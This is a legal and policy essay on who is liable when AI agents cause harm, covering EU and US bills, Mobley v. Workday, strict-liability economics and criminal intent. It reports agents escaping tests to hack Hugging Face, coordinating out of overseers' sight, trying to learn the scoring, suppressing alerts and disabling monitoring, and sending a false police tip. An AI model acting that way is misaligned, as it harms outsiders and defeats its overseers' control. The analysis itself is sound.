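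In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who claim that someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

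The withdrawal matters most for claims that product liability doesn't cover. A small firm that loses its customer list can't use the new product rules, nor can anyone whose complaint is about discrimination, privacy or lost money. The withdrawn directive would have made fault easier to prove, but only where national law already recognised the claim. It would also have applied to businesses that use AI, not only to the companies that make it. Without it, these victims depend on the ordinary fault rules of 27 countries and have to explain for themselves how the system went wrong.

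### The software company as the employer's agent

American job applicants have sued a developer for discrimination without claiming its software was a defective product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and none hired him. One rejection arrived before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

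Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. But federal employment discrimination laws also apply to an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on that basis, because Mobley had alleged that employers handed Workday part of the job of choosing candidates. She distinguished this from software that only applies criteria the employer set. She also warned that treating software decisions differently from human ones could "gut" anti-discrimination law.

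In May 2025 Lin provisionally let Mobley bring his age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or older whom Workday's tools had screened out since September 2020. The group could be enormous, since Workday said employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone, and the case hadn't reached trial by the end of 2025.

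*Mobley* depends on the word "agent" in particular statutes, so it wouldn't help someone whose files a Workday tool had deleted. But it shows that a developer takes on more legal risk when its product replaces a customer's judgement. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, calling the Assistant the customer's tool protected its developer. In *Mobley*, Lin looked at the job the employers had given Workday, and courts may do the same with companies that sell agents to approve loans or choose tenants.

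### Two proposals in Congress

US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want to settle by statute whether AI systems are products. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley asked why parents should be able to sue the maker of a toy car but not the maker of an AI system. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which the two introduced on 29 September 2025, would let victims sue an AI developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous.

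The bill covers more kinds of harm than the European directive, including financial and reputational injury, so the woman with 400 cartridges could use it. It counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer would find it hard to argue that it never designed its agent to delete anything. Developers couldn't use contracts to escape the bill's provisions or unreasonably limit their liability.

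A claimant who alleges careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. A developer would be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had "exercised all possible care", and the bill doesn't clearly require the claimant to prove an alternative. Courts would have to decide how far claimants could use the defect claim to avoid proving one. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Bexis also objects that the bill's findings rely on the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots, although no court had yet held a developer liable for such a death.

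Deployers would face less liability under the bill. They would be liable as developers if they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, or if the actual developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise a court would have to dismiss the claim against a deployer once a solvent developer was in the case. Carelessness isn't one of these grounds, so a firm like PocketOS that merely gave an agent too much access would escape liability under the bill. A victim could probably still sue it for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

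Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act) on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft, which is aimed at harm done by AI agents, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

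The two proposals could lead to different results when a good product fails. Suppose an agent makes one disastrous mistake in ten million tasks, and no known method would have prevented it. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court might well find that the agent wasn't unreasonably dangerous, in which case the victim would lose. Under a rule that makes developers pay however careful they were, the victim would presumably win.

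Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee and, like Warner's bill, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a competing draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would create similar claims against developers and override state AI rules. Another Senate bill would protect developers from liability for errors when professionals such as doctors use their products for clients, as long as the developers publish the products' known limits and aren't reckless.

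Liability also has supporters in the Trump administration, which has mostly resisted new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that legal experts doubted existing law was strong enough, and that there were few precedents on whether developers or users should pay.

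### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he also praised the flexibility of existing tort law, so he evidently thought victims had some recourse without a new statute. American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has argued since 2024 that training and releasing the most advanced AI systems should count as one of these activities.

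Supporters argue mainly that developers know far more about their models than anyone else. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute would let victims of catastrophic harm recover without proving negligence or a defect. Its one-page summary (2026) calls that proof an "impossible burden" when information about the relevant choices stays inside a few companies. The institute adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that can hardly test or fix the model.

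An example with invented figures shows how strict liability could change what a developer spends on safety. Suppose its agent would do $10 million of harm a year to outsiders if the company took no precautions. Confirmation steps and the tests that every competitor runs would cost $1 million and reduce the harm to $4 million. Running the agent through huge numbers of simulated tasks to find rare failures would cost another $1 million and reduce the harm to $2 million. A second review of every action would cost $3 million more and reduce the harm to $1 million.

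Outsiders know about the standard precautions but not about the simulations. If a victim has to prove carelessness, she can win only when the standard precautions are missing:

| Yearly safety spending | Harm that remains | Total cost to the developer if victims must prove carelessness | Total cost to the developer if it is strictly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| $1m | $4m | $1m | $5m |
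| $2m | $2m | $2m | $4m |
| $5m | $1m | $5m | $6m |

Under negligence the developer spends $1 million on safety, because it gains nothing by spending more. Under strict liability it spends $2 million, which is also best for society as a whole, since the extra $1 million prevents $2 million of harm. Strict liability doesn't push companies to prevent every accident, so the developer still doesn't buy the second review, which would cost $3 million and prevent $1 million of harm.

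The developer spends different amounts under the two rules only because the court lacks information. If the victim could prove that the simulations were available and worth their cost, a court would find a developer that skipped them careless, so the developer would spend the $2 million under either rule. Europe's disclosure rules could therefore achieve some of what strict liability is meant to achieve. They help less with precautions that nobody has invented yet. A developer that pays for all the harm has a reason to look for them, but a victim can hardly prove that a company was careless for not inventing one.

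Strict liability has this effect only if victims usually get paid. If only a third of the harm in the example led to compensation, the developer would pay about $2.3 million in total with the standard precautions and $2.7 million with the simulations, so it would go back to spending $1 million. The incentive also weakens if a single disaster could cost more than the company owns. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, while the company can still pay.

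### Useful products, careless users and open weights

The usual objection to strict liability is that it would keep useful products off the market. Suppose the agent in the example earns $3 million a year before paying for safety and compensation, and is worth $5 million more to its users than they pay. Under strict liability the developer's best option costs $4 million, so it loses $1 million a year and may withdraw the agent, even though the total benefits of $8 million are twice the costs. The developer could raise its prices, but some people would then stop using the agent. If the agent were worth no more to users than they paid, withdrawing it would be the right result. A negligence rule would then keep it on sale only because outsiders bore most of the harm.

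At the Senate hearing, Republicans such as Rick Scott and Joni Ernst worried less about particular products than about falling behind China. That concern applies to any rule that costs American developers money. It is a weaker objection to liability than to licensing, because under liability a developer can release its product immediately and pays only if the product does harm. Liability would also apply to foreign companies that sell in the United States, as long as victims could reach them through the courts.

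Strict liability might also make users less careful. A business that knows the developer will pay has less reason to keep a backup or limit an agent's access. The European directive lets courts reduce a victim's compensation if the victim was careless. If a careless deployer injures someone else, the deployer's carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim, but national law may let the developer recover some of the money from the deployer afterwards. Such a claim gives the deployer a reason to be careful, which it would lose if the law simply released it from liability, and spares the victim an argument about who did what.

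The objection is most serious for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer can't watch how people use the model, correct it after release or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. A developer that gives the model away also has no sales revenue from it to pay for insurance. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product can still be liable for the software's defects. The exemption may not protect a large company that gives its model away to attract customers to its other products.

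The AI LEAD Act would excuse developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". The bill's definition covers only changes that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. An open-weight licence usually permits people to retrain the model, and everyone expects them to do it. A developer that released its model so that others could change it might therefore have less protection than one whose customers changed its model without permission.

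## Who answers when an agent does what would be a crime for a person?

Under civil law, a developer may have to pay for harm it never meant to cause. For most serious crimes, though, a prosecutor has to prove mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A woman who mistakes someone else's suitcase for her own and takes it home from the airport isn't guilty of theft, because she didn't intend to steal it.

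This requirement protects people who make honest mistakes. But an AI agent can break into a computer even when no human meant it to. The agent has no state of mind that a court recognises, and everyone behind it may have an honest excuse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills and had given them fewer restrictions than its products have, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Hugging Face said the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no sign that they had altered its public models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. METR thought the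 agents' main goal was to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

The same acts by a human would be a felony, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That is true if the human meant to break in, but it is much less clear that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Many American states grade guilty states of mind roughly as the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws from 1962, does:

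| State of mind | What it means | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | He wanted the result | He tells an agent to break into a rival's server |
| Knowledge | He was practically certain of the result | He sets a task that he knows the agent can finish only by breaking in |
| Recklessness | He was aware of a serious risk and took it without a good reason | He reruns an agent that broke out last week, with the same controls |
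| Negligence | He overlooked a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | He never reads the reports of earlier break-outs |

The main US federal hacking law, the CFAA, requires intent, the most demanding mental state, for the break-in itself. Even its provision on reckless damage applies only if the person accessed the computer intentionally. Britain's Computer Misuse Act similarly requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised.

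OpenAI's staff intended to start a hacking test, but they presumably meant the agents to attack practice targets inside it, not Hugging Face. Courts sometimes transfer intent from one victim to another, so a man who shoots at his brother and kills a neighbour is still a murderer. But OpenAI was entitled to attack its own practice targets, so its staff had no criminal intent to transfer.

The agents' messages to one another may read like a plan to break in. A prosecutor could show them to a jury as evidence of what happened, but they are not evidence of what any employee wanted. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing on 30 September that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking law in such cases. According to Roll Call, he explained that legislators wrote the standard for human perpetrators.

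### Using an agent to commit a crime

A man who sends a seven-year-old into a shop to steal is guilty of theft, although the child isn't. Under federal law, anyone who wilfully causes another to do a criminal act can likewise be punished as if he had done it himself. Software is an easier case than a child, and criminals have used it to break into computers for decades.

Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told the Senate about one such attack, in which an AI model guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The model's help would not give the attacker a legal defence.

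Suppose instead that a sales manager tells an agent to get a competitor's price list by Friday and says he doesn't care how. The agent breaks into the competitor's server. The manager may say he expected it to call some customers. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the US Supreme Court set a demanding test in 2011. The manager must have believed it highly probable that the agent would do something illegal and taken deliberate steps to avoid finding out, so failing to think about it isn't enough. Even if he meets that test, a prosecutor would have to persuade the court that this kind of knowledge amounts to intentional access.

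This route to liability covers people who deliberately use an agent to commit a crime such as burglary, and perhaps some who word their instructions carefully to avoid explicitly asking for one. It doesn't cover Alice, who told her agent to check with her first, or an engineer who believed a test was sealed off from the internet.

### Taking a known risk

Testing a hacking agent isn't reckless just because the AI company knows it might escape, since a company can hardly find out how dangerous a model is without testing it. A prosecutor would have to show that particular people knew the containment was poor and went ahead when they could easily have improved it.

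Even this wouldn't be enough for a hacking conviction, because being reckless about whether an agent breaks in isn't the same as intentionally breaking in. Other crimes require less than intent. In 2020 the power company Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started a wildfire in California, though nobody there had wanted to kill anyone. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, a prosecutor might be able to charge the developer with manslaughter, but if the patient survived, the same careless test might not be a crime.

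Courts don't usually find that someone caused harm knowingly just because the harm was statistically almost certain over a large number of tasks. Suppose each task carries a one-in-a-million chance that the agent will break into somebody's computer, and the developer runs five million tasks. The chance of at least one break-in is then more than 99%, which looks like the practical certainty in the table. A construction company can likewise predict that a worker will die if it builds enough towers, but it doesn't knowingly kill him. A court would ask whether the work was worth the risk and whether the company took proper precautions, which are questions about recklessness or negligence.

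### Ignoring the warnings

In 1980 James Miller, who was squatting in a house in Birmingham, fell asleep holding a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he hadn't started the fire on purpose, he had a duty to do something once he knew about it.

The rule fits an engineer who sees that agents have entered another company's computers and leaves them running to find out how far they will get. She then plausibly intends the access to continue, though a prosecutor would still need to prove that she knew about it.

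The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The difference between ignoring and missing the signs may not matter much in a civil case, but it can matter a great deal in a criminal one, because only someone who has seen a sign can ignore it, and missing one is at most careless. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

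Some statutes remove the need to prove knowledge. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 under a food safety law because rats had got into food at one of the chain's warehouses. The government had warned him about conditions at the warehouses, but the law didn't require it to prove that he intended or knew of the offence. It was enough that he had the authority to prevent it and failed to. Congress has passed no such law about keeping AI agents contained.

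### Convicting the company

Under American federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The court attributes the employee's state of mind to the company, which it can't do if an AI agent acted and no employee had the required state of mind. A judge could try treating the agent as an employee, since a developer directs its agents more closely than most employers direct their staff. But this would extend a criminal rule to something that isn't a person, and courts normally resolve doubts about the scope of a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

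Knowledge is easier than intent to piece together from several people. In a 1987 case about a bank that failed to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Suppose one engineer at an AI company knows that agents escaped last month, another knows that the gap is still open, and a third has scheduled the next test. A prosecutor could combine these facts to argue that the company knew it was running a dangerous test. But the same method can't show that the company intended a break-in if none of its employees did.

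A British fraud offence avoids some of these difficulties. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that the directors knew. But somebody must still have committed the fraud, so the offence doesn't cover a deception that an AI agent produced and no human intended.

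### Weil's gap and Ohm's alternatives

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, thinks the law has a gap. If an agent does something for which a person could go to prison, it may be that "no one could be liable", as Stanciuc quotes him.

This seems right about criminal hacking law when nobody ordered, expected or noticed the break-in in time, but it is too strong if it includes civil law. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for testing its agents carelessly, although the rule against recovering purely financial losses might defeat much of the case. The CFAA also lets victims sue, but only someone who has violated the act, so Hugging Face would have the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor. The act also expressly bars suits under it for negligent software design.

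According to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm suggested that Congress change this by amending the CFAA so that people could sue AI developers and deployers for losses from an agent's cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability where an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. In the meantime, he thought state tort law and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices could provide some accountability.

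None of Ohm's civil routes carries the condemnation of a criminal conviction. That does not matter if OpenAI's staff took every sensible precaution and the agents escaped anyway, because then nobody deserves condemnation. But if the staff knew the containment was inadequate, the victims could fairly complain that the law treats a serious wrong as a matter of money.

### What California has to prove

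California sued OpenAI instead of prosecuting it. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Both claims are about how OpenAI ran its business, so the state doesn't have to prove that the agents intended anything, or that anyone at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face hacked.

The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in criminal law, because a practice only has to be likely to deceive the public. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while failing to follow its own policies. If so, the promise was misleading before any agent escaped. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, because a company can more easily defend a general statement that it takes safety seriously than a statement that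 it monitors every test.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a company's pollution of a river. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that governments and businesses shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from it. Knowledge matters to this claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. This may be why the complaint stresses that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous". But it is far easier to prove that a company knew a model was dangerous than that it intended a particular hack.

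OpenAI could answer that each break-in harmed a particular organisation, which can sue for itself, and that these injuries are private however many there are. Oklahoma's highest court took a similarly narrow view of public nuisance in 2021, when it overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. California's courts have been more receptive to such claims.

### Did OpenAI have reason to expect the attack?

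The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and deliberately left out or removed some protections during testing. California bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, so OpenAI probably can't argue that the agents acted alone, but it can still argue that nobody could have expected them to get out.

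*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also lists incidents involving RubyGems, where programmers share code; the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia; and Australian government websites. It alleges that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses, and that others gained administrator access to important systems at OpenAI.

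Whether OpenAI should have expected the July attack depends partly on how many tests produced the eighty failures. That many in a few hundred tests would be appalling, but in many millions they might be hard to avoid, though still serious. OpenAI may also say that it didn't know about several of the incidents when it ran the test, because it and others identified them only after July. The state would reply that better monitoring would have found them sooner.

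In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It also says it has published its own report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary. The point about other labs is weaker, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for going to sea without working radios, although most tugs didn't carry them. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would also find it harder to claim surprise.

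### What the state could win

California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations, and courts have discretion over that. If each of 80 incidents counts once, the maximum is $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If each misleading statement to each customer counts, and a million Californians received one, the maximum is $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of violations at $1,250 each.

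An order to change the testing could matter more than the money, but it will be difficult to write because a judge can't usefully order a company never to lose control of an agent. She could require an outside inspection before risky tests, or physical separation between test computers and the internet. Better monitoring alone may not be enough. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI found in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

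The suit may also produce a fuller explanation. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, redacted documents and other public information, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the case survives an early challenge, the state can demand internal records and question employees under oath. Their answers could show who knew what before the attack, which a prosecutor would also need to know. California normally gives a defendant 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer is due in mid-December at the earliest.

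Hugging Face may get little from the case. Restitution under the unfair competition law generally returns money the defendant took from people, but OpenAI took data and credentials. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, have affected outsiders. Its models got out of tests and breached other organisations, according to Stan (2026) in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, Stanciuc reports.

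In California, a person who reports a crime to the police knowing that the report is false commits an offence. When an AI agent makes the report, the act of reporting and the knowledge that the report is false can be separated. Suppose a tester invents a fraud to see how a model will react, and the model emails a real police force about it. The tester knows the fraud is imaginary but doesn't know that the model reported it. The model sent the report, but the law doesn't recognise it as knowing anything. So no person both sent the report and knew it was false, even though officers may waste days on it or turn up at an innocent person's door.

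After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models promptly and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

European regulators have stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have broken the act's rules intentionally or negligently, so the Commission wouldn't have to prove that anyone wanted an agent to escape. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the rules don't cover these incidents, because the agents escaped during tests and the act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale.

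### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 1 October, the day after the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would make both the developers of AI agents and their operators, roughly the users and deployers who run them, criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

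Accounts of the bill differ on what an operator must have known. Roll Call reported that Hawley's plan would make users liable if they deploy an agent recklessly. According to 葉, the bill makes operators liable if they know that their agent will "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss.

The difference could decide a case. Suppose the owner of a small shop has read that an agent occasionally breaks into other companies' systems, and she runs it anyway to collect prices. She may have been reckless, because she knew of the risk and ignored it. But she didn't know that the agent would break in, so she might escape liability under the stricter wording. It is also odd to call an agent reckless, since recklessness means knowingly disregarding a risk. A court would have to find a state of mind in the software, and the bill is needed because software doesn't have one. Under the simpler version,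 the court would avoid this problem by looking only at the operator.

葉 describes a duty for developers to take reasonable measures to prevent hacking. A developer that failed to do so would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much lower than the standard the CFAA applies now. The leading developers test their models for hacking skills and could hardly deny knowing about them, so most disputes would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

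On those terms, a prosecutor could have brought a case over Hugging Face without proving that anyone intended the attack. OpenAI knew its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did it. The prosecutor would have had to show that a reasonable company would have contained the agents better. But the bill can't be used to punish anyone for that attack, because the US Constitution forbids criminal laws that apply to past conduct.

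Murphy says executives should face punishment too, and possibly prison. Courts rarely jail people for negligence, but it does happen. In the 1990s a court sentenced Edward Hanousek, who supervised work on an Alaskan railway, to six months in prison after a digger punctured an oil pipeline while he was at home. Federal water pollution law punishes negligent spills, and a jury found that he had failed to protect the pipe.

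Nobody has as settled an idea of what a properly contained AI agent looks like as a pipeline supervisor has of a protected pipe. This matters because people need to know what the law requires before it can fairly send them to prison. Congress could address this by having a regulator publish minimum testing standards. It could also reserve prison for people who knowingly ignored a danger and use civil penalties for carelessness. Developers of open-weight models would need separate treatment, since users can remove the models' safeguards.

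The US attorney general and state attorneys general would enforce the bill. States sometimes bring civil suits under federal statutes but seldom prosecute federal crimes, so their role would probably be mainly civil. Still, a state like California could act even if the administration in Washington preferred not to, without having to apply public nuisance law to an AI agent.

### Bessent's case for existing law

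Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Hawley both want the creators of AI to be liable. Talking about agents that crash a hospital or shut down a bank, Hawley said "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". The two disagree about whether current law already makes creators liable.

California's suit gives Bessent some support, since it relies on laws much older than AI agents. If it succeeds, other states can copy it, and developers will have a reason to test more carefully without any new federal rule. An early statute might also lock in standards that engineers soon find to be wrong. But the suit could take years, and it depends on a state with the money and the will to fight one of the world's richest start-ups.

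The administration has also relied on promises. On 29 September, AI executives at the White House signed what President Trump called a "morally binding" commitment to certain safety values. A moral promise doesn't let a victim sue, but the FTC could treat a company's public promise as deceptive if the company never meant to keep it or misdescribed what it was doing.

In hacking cases, Bessent's principle conflicts with the current CFAA, because victims can't use the act to sue over negligently designed software. Congress would have to amend the act to allow such suits.
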